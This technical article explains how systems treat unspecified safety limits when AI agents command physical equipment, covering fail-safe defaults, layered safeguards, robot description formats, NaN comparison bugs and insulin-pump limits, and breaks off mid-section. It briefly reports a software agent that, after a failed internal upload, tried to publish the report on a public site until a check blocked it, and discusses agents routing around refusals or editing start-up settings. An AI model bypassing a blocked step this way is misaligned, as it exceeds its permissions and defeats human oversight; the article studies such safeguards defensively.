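# Default action limits for AI agents that control physical systems

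## Limits, defaults and layers of protection

An AI agent controls a physical system by sending commands to devices, such as a temperature to a heater, a position to a robot arm, or a current to a laser. An action limit is a stated restriction on such commands. It may restrict a command's size, how fast a value changes, how long an action lasts, how much the agent does in total, or which devices and places it may affect. Often nobody has stated the limit that turns out to matter. The outcome then depends on how the system treats a missing limit and whether anything else can prevent the command from causing damage.

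Suppose a researcher in a laboratory tells an AI agent to "warm the sample". The agent picks a temperature and sends it to the driver, the software that turns commands into signals for the heater. The driver accepts any number, and nobody has recorded a maximum for this heater or this sample. The agent might choose 37 °C, or 95 °C because many laboratory procedures use that temperature, or 370 °C because it misplaced a decimal point.

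Laboratories are starting to work this way. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common specification for drivers that let agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms through basic commands such as "set temperature". Much of what an agent needs to know about a machine has so far been in paper manuals or known only to the machine's users. Under the standard, users write this information down in ordinary language or give it to an agent that interviews them. The driver then produces a reference file that includes the safety limits the driver will enforce. Any limit that no user mentioned would presumably be missing from the file.

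### Four responses to a missing limit

When a limit is unspecified, meaning nobody has set it, the system's default determines what happens to the commands it would have covered. With no maximum temperature set, the heater's driver could pass on any temperature, refuse to heat until someone supplies a maximum, heat only up to a low preset value such as 40 °C, or stop and ask a person.

When no temperature limit has been set, a system that passes on any temperature has a permissive default, because it treats the missing limit as "no limit". A system that refuses, or heats only to a low preset temperature, has a restrictive default. If the system instead asks a person to decide, the result depends on how closely that person pays attention.

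If the agent requests 95 °C and the preset maximum is 40 °C, the driver can reject the command or clamp it, which means replacing the requested number with the nearest permitted one. Clamping keeps the experiment going, but unless the driver reports the change, the agent will interpret its next measurements as though the sample were at 95 °C. Somebody who knows the equipment also has to choose the preset, because 40 °C is cautious for a flask of water but far too hot for a sample that has to stay frozen.

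### Kinds of limit

A heater can stay below its maximum temperature and still do damage. For the same heater, a designer might want to restrict:

- the size of a command (no setpoint above 60 °C);
- the rate of change (no more than 2 °C a minute, because glass cracks);
- the duration (no more than an hour of heating without a new command);
- the running total (only so much heat into one sample in a day, however many commands deliver it);
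- the scope (this heater, and not the one on the next bench);
- the conditions under which the command is valid (no heating unless the lid is closed and the stirrer is turning).

Real systems usually cover some of these and miss others. *APEXA* (2026) describes language-model agents for work at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Server software runs five fixed checks before any motor command goes out. They cover the limit switches, the permitted range of positions, any single move of more than half the motor's travel, the velocity, and the length of a continuous movement. None of them keeps a running total, so a long series of moves, each just under half the travel, would pass the check on large moves.

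A team can also write a limit down without building it into the machine. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs equipment that coats mirrors with very thin layers. The control software enforces the interlocks, but the limits on how fast the power may rise, how thick the coating may get and how long a run may last are only project policy. The machine does not enforce these three limits, so its default for each is permissive.

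### Fail-safe design

Engineers had to deal with missing signals long before anyone worried about missing numbers in a software driver, and the railway air brake is the usual example. In the simplest version, the train driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brake shoes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse reversed this by using pressure in the pipe to hold the brakes off. In his system, each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air. If a hose bursts, the pressure in the pipe drops, and a valve on each car feeds the stored air to the brakes, which stops the train.

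The safe state of a system is the condition it goes to when something fails. For the train, this means the brakes are on. For a heater, it probably means the power is off, and for some equipment it is the last setpoint known to be safe. A design is fail-safe if a foreseeable failure leads to the safe state.

That definition covers only foreseeable failures, so a train with fail-safe brakes can still run away. The air brake responds to a sudden loss of pressure, but a slow leak may not trigger an emergency application. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can also drain the reservoirs faster than they refill, which weakens the brakes while the train is still on the slope.

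### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

Computing has its own version of the idea in access control, which determines which users may read which files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, a user starts with no access, and the system grants access only when a rule allows it. The alternative is to start with full access and list the exceptions.

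Their main reason was that mistakes are easier to notice in systems that deny access by default. If an administrator gets a rule wrong in such a system, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, who then complains, and the administrator fixes the rule. In a system that allows access unless a rule denies it, a mistake tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and this can go unnoticed for a long time because normal use does not reveal it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of any large system will have given some objects too little thought, and access to those objects will depend entirely on the default.

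The same reasoning applies to the heater. If the driver refuses to heat without a maximum, the researcher learns on the first morning that the maximum is missing, but if it accepts any temperature, the researcher won't notice the gap as long as the agent happens to choose sensible ones. arc42, an online reference on software quality, treats the 1975 principle and the engineering practice of cutting power to reach a safe state as the same concept.

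Refusing commands by default does not always make a physical system safe. Refusing a request to read a file leaves the file unchanged, but a machine that is refused a command keeps doing whatever it was doing. If a driver rejects "cool to 20 °C", a hot heater stays hot. A sensible default for the heater would therefore restrict heating and leave cooling unrestricted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which also needs a different default in each direction, since outsiders cannot use it to enter but insiders may use it in an emergency. For some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, stopping is itself harmful.

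Access is also usually either granted or denied, whereas commands to a machine involve amounts that add up. For example, a robot arm can travel a long way in a hundred small movements, each within the limit.

The argument about mistakes also assumes that a refusal reaches someone who will complain. An agent may receive the refusal instead and try something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from software work in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public site, but an automated check blocked it. A driver should report refusals to a person as well as to the agent, because otherwise much of the benefit that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind is lost.

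Finally, Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about attackers. They deliberately left accident prevention out of their definition of protection because a mechanism that users can bypass helps against mistakes but has little value against a systematic attack. A missing heater limit is mainly a problem of mistakes, so a limit that a technician can override may still be well worth having. An agent that looks for a way round a refusal fits neither category neatly, because it intends no attack but may try many more routes than a careless person would. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. On that reading, a permissive default is a reason to review the design and check whether somebody has dealt with the danger in another way.

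### When a restrictive default is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the two ways of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the unlimited action does harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of a needless refusal, meaning one that blocks an action which would have gone well. Allowing the action costs p·H on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p)·C. The system should therefore restrict when

p·H > (1 − p)·C, which is the same as p > C / (H + C).

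Suppose that overheating would wreck a $200,000 instrument, and that a needless refusal costs $50 of a technician's time. The driver should refuse an unlimited command if the chance that it does the damage is above 50 / 200,050, or about 1 in 4,000. For a $500 hotplate, that threshold rises to about 9%, and accepting any temperature may well be the reasonable choice.

Nobody knows p for a limit that nobody has considered, but the rule still shows how much evidence a permissive default would need. To be 95% confident that p is below the threshold of one in 4,000, a laboratory needs roughly 12,000 comparable commands in a row without an accident, because a run that long would still occur about 5% of the time if p were exactly one in 4,000. Few laboratories have such a record for any one instrument, and commands issued by an earlier agent arguably don't count as evidence about a new one.

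The rule also leaves out the option of asking a person. The best figures on how well this works are for software agents and come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. It reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

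In the heater example, with p at one in 1,000, allowing the command costs $200 on average and refusing it costs about $50. Asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands leaves about $173 of expected harm, before counting the reviewer's time, so a reviewer of this quality is nearly the same as no limit. A technician who gets one question a week about a heater on her own bench would probably do better, since the testers were working in an artificial environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic's data give some support to this, as users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

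A more serious omission is that refusals change what people do next. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes "psychological acceptability", meaning that a protection mechanism must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a routine. Factory experience shows that people otherwise bypass it. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from the German social accident insurance body DGUV, cites a 2006 study which found that people had bypassed over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports a later survey of 840 occupational safety specialists, who estimated that safeguards had been tampered with on more than a quarter of machines and that this caused about 10,000 injuries a year.

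People who bypass safeguards often have a practical reason. DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* found that tampering happened mainly during set-up, fault-fixing and retooling, and that a major motive was wanting to see the process. Some maintenance was impossible with the safeguard in place. Software users behave similarly. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

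A refusal therefore costs more than the $50 of somebody's time, because a technician who tires of refusals and switches the limit off also removes the protection from every later command. If a quarter of laboratories did so (a share borrowed from the German survey purely for illustration), the average cost of the restrictive default in the example above would rise from about $50 to about $87 per command. That is still well below the $200 for allowing everything, but with a less dangerous instrument the restrictive default could lose its advantage altogether. People have much more reason to disable a limit if the driver interrupts them every morning than if it requires a maximum only once, when somebody installs the heater.

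### The layers around a command

Many designers would say the software limit hardly matters because another layer will catch the error. There are usually several other layers, and they catch different errors.

A software limit compares the command with a permitted range. It catches a bad number, provided that someone entered the range correctly.

A watchdog is a timer that forces the safe state when expected signals stop arriving. Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions* documents one on the WAM, a robot arm. While the arm is active, the safety system shuts it down if the control computer or any motor controller stops communicating for more than 16 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 16 millimetres in that time. The watchdog protects against a crashed program or a loose cable, but not against a program that sends the wrong commands on time.

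The WAM has default limits on speed and torque to protect against wrong commands. If the elbow or the end of the arm exceeds one metre per second, the safety system idles the motors, which then brake and ignore any torque command. If the speed has not fallen below the limit half a second later, the system goes to a full emergency stop and removes the motor voltage. Users can change the speed and torque limits in software, but the defaults return when the arm next powers up, so a limit loosened for one experiment does not stay loose for the next person. Barrett also notes that the speed measurement does not include tool motion caused by the wrist, so a tool held by the arm can move faster than the limit.

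An interlock prevents an action unless a physical condition holds, such as a closed door. An emergency stop lets a person stop the motion, but it works only if they are watching and react in time. A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that a robot arm cannot pass. The nearest equivalent on a heater is a thermal fuse, which melts and breaks the circuit. Some systems also have a simpler, trusted fallback controller that takes over when the main one leaves its permitted range.

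An independent safeguard is a protective device that works even if the controller, its software and its sensors are all wrong. The thermal fuse meets this definition, but the driver's software limit does not, and the other devices have to be judged case by case. In the mirror-coating system, the control application enforces the interlocks on the same path that serves the operators' panels. The advantage is that any interlock that stops a person at the panel also stops the agent, but a fault in the application could disable the controls and the interlocks together. The WAM's speed limit is partly independent. It sits on a separate safety board, but a configuration message can change it, so its independence depends on who, or what, can send that message.

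### Why independence matters

A demand is an occasion when a layer has to act. Suppose a heater has a software limit and a separate temperature cutout, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the two layers fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables two or more layers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, collect definitions from several industries, all of which involve a shared cause or failures that coincide. For the heater, the shared cause could be a single temperature sensor that feeds both layers and reads too low, a technician who types the same wrong maximum into both, or an agent with permission to edit both settings.

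Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If each layer fails in 0.01 of demands and a tenth of those failures are shared, the shared failures disable both layers in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. Each layer's independent failures occur in 0.009 of demands, and they coincide in 0.009² = 0.000081 of demands. The total is about 0.0011, or once in 925 demands, which is roughly eleven times the rate if all failures were independent. Shared failures account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

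| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail once in about |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 5% | 1,700 demands |
| 10% | 925 demands |
| 20% | 480 demands |

A tenth is not a pessimistic figure. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, searched some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for failures with a shared cause. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

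Those figures describe components of the same kind, such as two valves. A software limit and a thermal fuse have much less in common, so their beta factor could be far lower. It could easily be higher for a software limit and a software interlock that run on the same computer and read the same sensor. The number of layers alone is therefore not enough to judge how well a system is protected. Before the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses and the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, people had trusted one layer to cover for another.

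### What a loose software limit does to the hardware

Layers also affect each other without sharing faults, because the software limit determines how often the hardware has to act.

Suppose the agent sends 100 dangerously hot commands a year. A software limit that fails once in 100 demands stops 99 of them, leaving about one a year for the cutout to stop. If the software limit is removed, or left unspecified with a permissive default, the cutout has to stop all 100. The cutout also fails once in 100 demands, so the laboratory should expect about one accident a year. With both layers in place and failing independently, it should expect one a century. If the two layers share a tenth of their failures, it should expect one about every nine years.

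The cutout's past record is weaker evidence of its reliability than people tend to assume. In ten years behind a working software limit, it will have faced about ten demands, and a device that fails once in 100 demands has a 90% chance of handling all ten. If a laboratory relaxes the software limit because the cutout has never let anything through, it is relying on a record of about ten demands, and the cutout will then face a hundred more every year.

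## What robot software does when no limit is given

Robot builders often leave limit checks to software that somebody else wrote. They enter the limits in a file that describes the robot, and other programs read the file and act on it. A common format is the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which comes from ROS, the Robot Operating System, a free collection of software for building robots. A URDF file lists a robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. For a hinge joint, the line about limits can look like this:

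`<limit lower="-1.57" upper="1.57" effort="100" velocity="1"/>`

This joint may turn 1.57 radians (90 degrees) either way from zero, at no more than one radian per second. "Effort" means force or torque, so the motor may apply up to 100 newton-metres.

Suppose an agent wants to turn the joint by 45 degrees and sends the number 45, which the software reads as 45 radians, or about seven full turns. If the software clamps the command, the joint stops at 90 degrees, which is twice what the agent wanted but within the range the builder allowed. If the builder left out part of the line that sets the joint's limits, the outcome depends on the tool, and sometimes on its version.

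### Defaults in description files

URDF has three versions, and a file that does not state its version counts as 1.0. According to *urdfdom*, ROS's documentation for the library that reads these files, missing position limits in versions 1.0 and 1.1 default to zero. The hinge then cannot turn, and the builder discovers this on the first attempt to move it. If the speed or effort limit is missing, the file fails to load.

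A range of zero is restrictive but can still cause harm. If the arm is already at 60 degrees and the software clamps every position command to zero, the first command, whatever its value, could swing the arm back by 60 degrees. ros2_control, the ROS framework that passes commands from controllers to hardware, guards against this. Its *joint_limits Namespace Reference* describes a function that computes the permitted positions and raises an error if the joint is already outside its range.

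Version 1.2 changes both defaults. Hinge and sliding joints must now have position limits, but a missing speed or effort limit becomes infinity. It also adds limits on acceleration, deceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These also default to infinity, except that a missing deceleration limit takes the value of the acceleration limit if there is one.

A builder might well move to version 1.2 to add an acceleration limit, but that change also removes the check that would have caught a forgotten speed limit. Few robots are likely to be affected so far, since ROS's *Changelog for package urdfdom* dates support for version 1.1 to February 2026, and 1.2 is newer.

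The change has some merit. If a speed limit is required, a builder who only wants the file to load can enter 1,000, and a later reader may think that number was chosen carefully. Infinity at least looks like a missing value. But once the library has filled in infinity, a program that uses the data later may not be able to distinguish it from a limit the builder chose.

The simulator Gazebo uses another format, SDF, whose default limits are all permissive. Gazebo's *JointAxis Class Reference* gives default position limits of minus and plus 10¹⁶, in radians or metres. For a sliding joint, that is a little over a light year in each direction. Speed and effort limits default to infinity, so Gazebo enforces no effort limit by default.

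MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to train robot controllers, can clamp the control signal to a stated range. An older version of its plugin for the Unity game engine does this only if a flag in *MjActuator.cs* is true. The code gives the flag no initial value, so C# sets it to false, and the plugin does not clamp unless the user asks for it.

| Tool | What is missing | What happens | Default |
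|---|---|---|---|
| URDF 1.0 and 1.1 | Position limits | The range is zero to zero | Restrictive |
| URDF 1.0 and 1.1 | Speed or effort limit | The file does not load | Restrictive |
| URDF 1.2 | Position limits of a hinge or sliding joint | The file does not load | Restrictive |
| URDF 1.2 | Speed, effort, acceleration or jerk limit | Infinity | Permissive |
| SDF | Position limits | ±10¹⁶ radians or metres | Permissive |
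| SDF | Speed or effort limit | Infinity | Permissive |
| MuJoCo's Unity plugin (older version) | The flag that turns on clamping | No clamping | Permissive |
| ros2_control, Jazzy release | The setting that enforces limits | No enforcement | Permissive |
| ros2_control, development version | The setting that enforces limits | Clamping to the stated limits | Restrictive |

If a developer forgets to set a position limit, the joint won't turn under URDF 1.0, and the file won't load under URDF 1.2. Under SDF, the agent's command of 45 would turn the joint seven times in simulation. On a real arm, seven turns would probably tear the cables that run through the joint.

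Motion planners such as MoveIt can also plan by default at a fraction of each joint's maximum speed, unless the user asks for more. This helps a beginner whose robot is described correctly, but it cannot make up for a missing maximum, because scaling down an infinite limit leaves it infinite.

### Limits that the software does not enforce

The last two rows of the table show a different gap, where a builder can fill in every field and still have no limits because software may read a limit without anything enforcing it. According to the ROS changelog, ros2_control only gained the components that enforce URDF limits in January 2025, and a setting turns them on or off.

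In ros2_control's Jazzy release, which is older but still supported, the setting that enforces command limits is off by default. *Controller Manager* states that in this case "no limits will be enforced." In the development version the setting is on by default, and the software clamps any command outside the limits. A team that develops on the newer version and then installs the same files on a Jazzy machine would lose its limits unless somebody switches the setting on. In both versions the setting is read-only while the program runs, so an agent cannot turn it off during a task, although an agent that can edit the start-up files could turn it off for the next one.

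For the example joint, the speed limit matters as much as the range. By default, ros2_control sends commands to the hardware 100 times a second. With a limit of one radian per second, the target position can move by at most 0.01 radians per command, so a 90-degree turn takes about a second and a half. Without the limit, one command can tell the motor to turn the full 90 degrees, and the arm will move as fast as the motor can drive it.

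Builders can also switch off enforcement for one joint, or for one type of command to that joint. When limits are active, ros2_control prints the limits it is using to the log at start-up. In the documentation's example, the joint has position, speed and effort limits, but the entries for acceleration, deceleration and jerk read "false [nan]". Anyone who reads the log can easily spot a missing limit.

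ros2_control also ignores incomplete soft limits. Some builders add these limits to begin slowing a joint before it reaches the end of its range. They require four numbers, so if a builder enters only three, the joint has no soft limit.

People may interpret a limit differently even when the software enforces it. The ros2_control PMC, the committee that runs the project, asked for comments on the new acceleration and jerk limits in its *Proposal to Extend JointLimits in URDF*. One developer replied that in past teams some members had taken the position limit to be the mechanical stop, and others the point at which software cuts off the command. If one colleague enters the position of the mechanical stop and another assumes that the number includes a margin, the software will allow the arm to drive into the stop.

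Another participant in the same discussion treats these numbers as the hardware's limits and uses them as "the last layer of protection". On a Jazzy machine with default settings, ros2_control would not provide that protection.

### How a comparison lets a missing limit through

The "nan" in the start-up log stands for "not a number", a special value that programs often use for missing data. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, testing whether a number is greater or smaller than NaN always gives "false". A laboratory's own driver may compare the command directly with the stored limit. If the limit is NaN, a driver that rejects commands greater than the limit will allow every command, while one that accepts only commands smaller than the limit will block them all. ros2_control avoids this problem by storing a separate yes-or-no flag for each limit.

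Here are two ways to write the same check in Python, for a joint whose maximum speed nobody entered:

```python
limit = float("nan")

def check_a(command):
    if abs(command) > limit:
        return "reject"
    return "send"

def check_b(command):
    if abs(command) <= limit:
        return "send"
    return "reject"
```

Suppose the agent asks for 50 radians per second. `check_a` tests whether 50 is greater than NaN. This is false, so the program skips the rejection and sends the command. `check_b` tests whether 50 is less than or equal to NaN. This is also false, so the program skips the line that sends the command and rejects the command instead. The first check therefore has a permissive default and the second a restrictive one, though the programmers may not have thought about defaults.

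With a limit of 2, both functions send 1.5 and reject 50. They agree on every ordinary number, so a test that sets a limit and uses ordinary commands won't show the difference. `check_a` has the same flaw when the limit is valid but the command is NaN, perhaps because the agent's calculation divided zero by zero. It sends the NaN to the motor, while `check_b` rejects it.

The second version is still not enough, because a missing limit can take other forms.

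| Stored limit | `check_a` with a command of 50 | `check_b` with a command of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| NaN | Sends | Rejects |
| Infinity | Sends | Sends |
| `None` (Python's empty value) | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |

URDF 1.2 and SDF set a missing speed limit to infinity, which passes both checks. If the field is absent altogether, the result depends on how the program looks it up. In Python, `limits["max_speed"]` raises an error, while `limits.get("max_speed", float("inf"))` returns infinity. A programmer can easily replace the first with the second to avoid the error. In JavaScript, an absent field behaves like NaN, so `check_a` would send the command without an error.

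A safer test requires a real limit before it compares anything:

```python
if math.isfinite(limit) and abs(command) <= limit:
    return "send"
return "reject"
```

This check rejects the command if either the limit or the command is NaN or infinite. If the limit is `None`, the program stops with an error, which also blocks the command unless another part of the program catches the error and continues.

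Clamping also needs care when the limit is NaN. For a command of 50 in Python, `min(50, limit)` returns 50, but `min(limit, 50)` returns NaN. The order of the arguments determines whether the motor receives the full command or NaN.

### Labels on an agent's tools

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol instead of calling a robot's driver directly. The protocol is an open standard through which an agent's software (the client) finds and calls tools that another program (the server) offers. A server might offer a tool called "move_arm" and label it, for instance, as only reading data or as one that may be destructive.

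A cautious client treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and asks the user before calling it. This default is restrictive, but the label is only advice, and another client can ignore it. A server can also attach the wrong label, and a user who approves nearly every request, as users of Claude Code do, will probably approve this one too. The label also applies to the whole tool, so it is the same whether the agent asks the arm to move at one centimetre per second or two metres per second. The server or the driver behind it still has to check the speed, as drivers under the Model Hardware Standard are supposed to.

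### Checks between the agent and the robot

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts several checks between a language-model agent and a robot. The agent cannot send raw commands to the hardware. Instead, it writes a "session" that states the goal, the robot, the conditions for starting, the limits on execution and the criteria for success. A separate program then compares the session with what the robot can do, including its timing constraints and safety settings. If they are incompatible, the program rejects the session before the agent gets any access to the robot.

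The system also gives each session a list of permitted operations, which excludes dangerous ones unless somebody has explicitly authorised them. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to a robot. While a session runs, other components clamp and filter its actions, and a watchdog checks whether it is still responding.

Liu and colleagues give final authority to safeguards local to the robot, which cover workspace bounds, speed limits, malformed commands, emergency stops and the timing of actions. This is sensible for an industrial arm whose own controller holds it to 250 mm/s in manual mode, even if the session allows a higher speed. A home-made arm built from hobby motors may have no such controller. Its local safeguards would then be more software written by the person who left out the limit, so they would not be independent of the other layers.

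The paper's abstract lists no test of these checks. The evaluations it lists cover planning in games, the use of one protocol on more than 19 kinds of robot, and performance on standard manipulation tasks. A robot can do well on all of them without ever receiving a command that the checks should stop.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a comparable layer, but only in simulation. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Simpler filters that only check an action before it starts did equally well on this measure. The layer's advantage came from monitoring during execution. When conditions changed partway through a task, a system without the layer always continued unsafely, while a system with it did so 22.2% of the time. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but a simulation includes faults such as loose sensors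 or calibration drift only if someone programs them in.

### Moving a configuration from a simulator to a real machine

Permissive defaults are easy to defend in a simulator, where an arm can spin seven times without breaking anything. Researchers may want to see what a design could do with a stronger motor than anyone has built, and a hidden limit could spoil the experiment by changing the results without their knowledge. Learning algorithms also need to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Gymnasium, a common interface between these algorithms and simulated environments, allows an environment to be defined with infinite action bounds.

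An agent should refuse a command when the probability of harm exceeds C / (H + C), where H is the cost of the harm and C is the cost of a needless refusal. In a simulator, H is about zero, so the threshold is about 100% and the agent should never refuse. If the team loads the same file onto a $50,000 arm and a needless refusal still costs $50, the threshold falls to about one in 1,000. The unchanged file therefore needs a completely different default on the arm.

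Months of successful simulation do little to reveal a missing limit. Even abnormal use may not expose it, because a violent movement in a simulator causes no real damage or injury and the next run starts afresh.

Limits set in a simulator may also fail to carry over to the robot. The ros2_control documentation on connecting to MuJoCo gives the example of a joint whose simulated motor accepts commands from 0 to 2, but the matching ros2_control entry has no range for position commands. ros2_control takes its limits from the robot description, so the builder has to state the range there as well. A builder who assumes the range carried over will have one limit in simulation and another, or none, on the robot.

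Qin and colleagues argue that the rules should depend on where the agent is working, because an action that is acceptable in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot or need approval when people are nearby. In their framework, each environment has its own profile of permitted actions. The same approach works for missing limits. A simulator can treat a blank field as unlimited, while the driver for the real arm won't start until every limit it needs is a finite number. The builder then has to supply the missing limits only once, when installing the robot.

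Some joints, such as the axle of a wheel, have no position limit, and a driver that required a number would lead the builder to invent one. URDF already avoids this by letting the builder declare such a joint "continuous", meaning it can turn without limit. A blank field on any other joint can then only mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

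## Insulin controllers whose default limit is zero

In older URDF files, a missing position limit defaults to zero, and the robot's joint cannot move until someone sets the limit. OpenAPS, a free program that adjusts insulin pumps, also treats one missing limit as zero, but the pump still works because that limit applies only to extra insulin.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Many wear a pump that delivers a slow background dose all day and a larger single dose, or bolus, when they eat. An automated system adds a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm that uses the readings to adjust the pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little usually causes harm more slowly but can also be fatal.

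OpenAPS is conventional control software, not an AI agent. According to its reference design, it contains no complicated machine learning, and its original algorithm, oref0, works out doses with the same simple sums that patients use. It is a useful case because its developers had to choose a default for a number that new users might not know, in code those users would rely on while asleep.

### A limit on extra insulin

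"Insulin on board" is insulin the body has received but not yet used. OpenAPS counts it relative to the normal background dose, so the net amount is zero if the pump has delivered only that dose, positive after extra insulin, and negative after the pump has delivered less than usual.

Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. If no extra insulin is still active from earlier, this person needs two more units. The oref0 algorithm cannot give a bolus, but it can change the background rate for half an hour at a time. If the normal rate is 1.0 unit an hour, delivering two extra units in half an hour would require a rate of 5.0 units an hour.

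A setting called maximum IOB (insulin on board) restricts this. OpenAPS will not raise the rate if that would push the net amount, not counting the user's own boluses, above the maximum. If the user doesn't set a maximum, it is zero. The pump then stays at 1.0 unit an hour, and the person in the example has to take a bolus to bring the glucose down.

The rate can still rise after the controller has withheld insulin. If the pump has been off for half an hour, the net amount is about minus 0.5 units. Once glucose starts to recover, the controller may add up to 0.5 units to bring the net amount back to zero. The default therefore caps a running total, unlike the motor checks in *APEXA*.

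The limit also protects users from double dosing. Most pumps have a calculator that suggests a bolus, but it counts only insulin from earlier boluses. If OpenAPS had already delivered two extra units through the background rate, the calculator would not count them and could suggest the same two units again.

The sample settings in OpenAPS's *Understanding the determine-basal logic* allow at most one unit of extra insulin still to act, for a person whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit. That insulin can lower the person's glucose by at most about 40 mg/dL, such as from 120 to 80. With a maximum of three units, glucose could fall by 120 mg/dL, which would be life-threatening from the same starting point. Even the one-unit maximum leaves a risk if the sensor sticks at a high reading overnight, because the controller would keep replacing the extra insulin as the body used it up, whereas with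 a maximum of zero there would be none to replace.

### Different defaults for adding and withholding

OpenAPS can reduce insulin without any configuration. If glucose falls below a threshold, by default 30 mg/dL under the target range, the controller sets the background insulin rate to zero for 30 minutes and renews the command as long as glucose is not rising.

Adding insulin and withholding it have different defaults because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. For the person in the example, half an hour without the background dose means half a unit too little insulin, which leaves glucose about 20 mg/dL higher than it would have been. The person can correct that later, but nobody can remove insulin from the body. The rule that weighs the harm of a bad action against the harm of a needless refusal therefore requires much stronger evidence for adding insulin than for withholding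 it.

Withholding insulin for long enough is still dangerous. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a Tandem Diabetes Care phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries from a different fault that could stop delivery on Tandem's Mobi pump.

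OpenAPS's safe state is the normal background dose, not an idle pump. When data are missing or contradictory, the controller returns to that dose. If the controller itself crashes, its last temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the normal schedule. This expiry works much like a watchdog timer but needs no extra device. It does not help when a sensor reads falsely low for hours, because the controller would keep renewing a temporary rate of zero.

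### The limit on the rate

OpenAPS also limits how fast the pump may deliver insulin. The highest temporary rate is the smallest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest background rate of the day, and four times the current background rate. With a pump maximum of 3.0 units an hour, a highest background rate of 1.2 and a current rate of 1.0, the limit is

min(3.0, 3 × 1.2, 4 × 1.0) = min(3.0, 3.6, 4.0) = 3.0 units an hour.

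Here the pump's setting determines the limit. Other settings, and mistakes in them, give different results:

| Situation | Pump's maximum | 3 × highest rate | 4 × current rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| At night, with a current rate of 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Somebody enters the pump's maximum as 30 | 30 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Somebody enters the maximum as 30 and the current rate as 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

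A mistake in the pump's maximum alone barely changes the limit. The background rates are a good second check because the pump uses them every day, so a badly wrong one soon shows up in the person's glucose, while a maximum that is far too high may go unnoticed for years.

OpenAPS intends the limit to be low enough that a person can offset any excess insulin by eating. At 3.0 units an hour, the example pump delivers 2 units an hour more than normal. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, as in OpenAPS's sample settings, the person would need to eat an extra 20 grams an hour, roughly the amount in a glass of fruit juice. That works for someone who is awake and notices the problem, but a sleeping person depends on the maximum IOB, or on an alarm that may use the same faulty sensor.

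### How independent the pump's limit is

The pump enforces its own maximum and ignores any command for a higher rate. This limit doesn't depend on the glucose sensor or OpenAPS's calculations, so it holds even if both are wrong. OpenAPS also queries the pump after each command to check that the new rate has taken effect, so it detects when a command has been ignored.

The pump enforces its limit independently of OpenAPS, but the value of that limit is much less independent. The same user typically sets both the pump's maximum and OpenAPS's maximum IOB, perhaps with the same misunderstanding. OpenAPS also uses the pump's maximum in its own calculation, so a wrong value affects both layers. If a parent copied another child's settings into the pump, the background rates would be wrong too, and the two multipliers would give no protection. The pump's limit therefore protects well against a software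 fault but poorly against a user who has misunderstood the dose.

### Why oref0 cannot give a bolus

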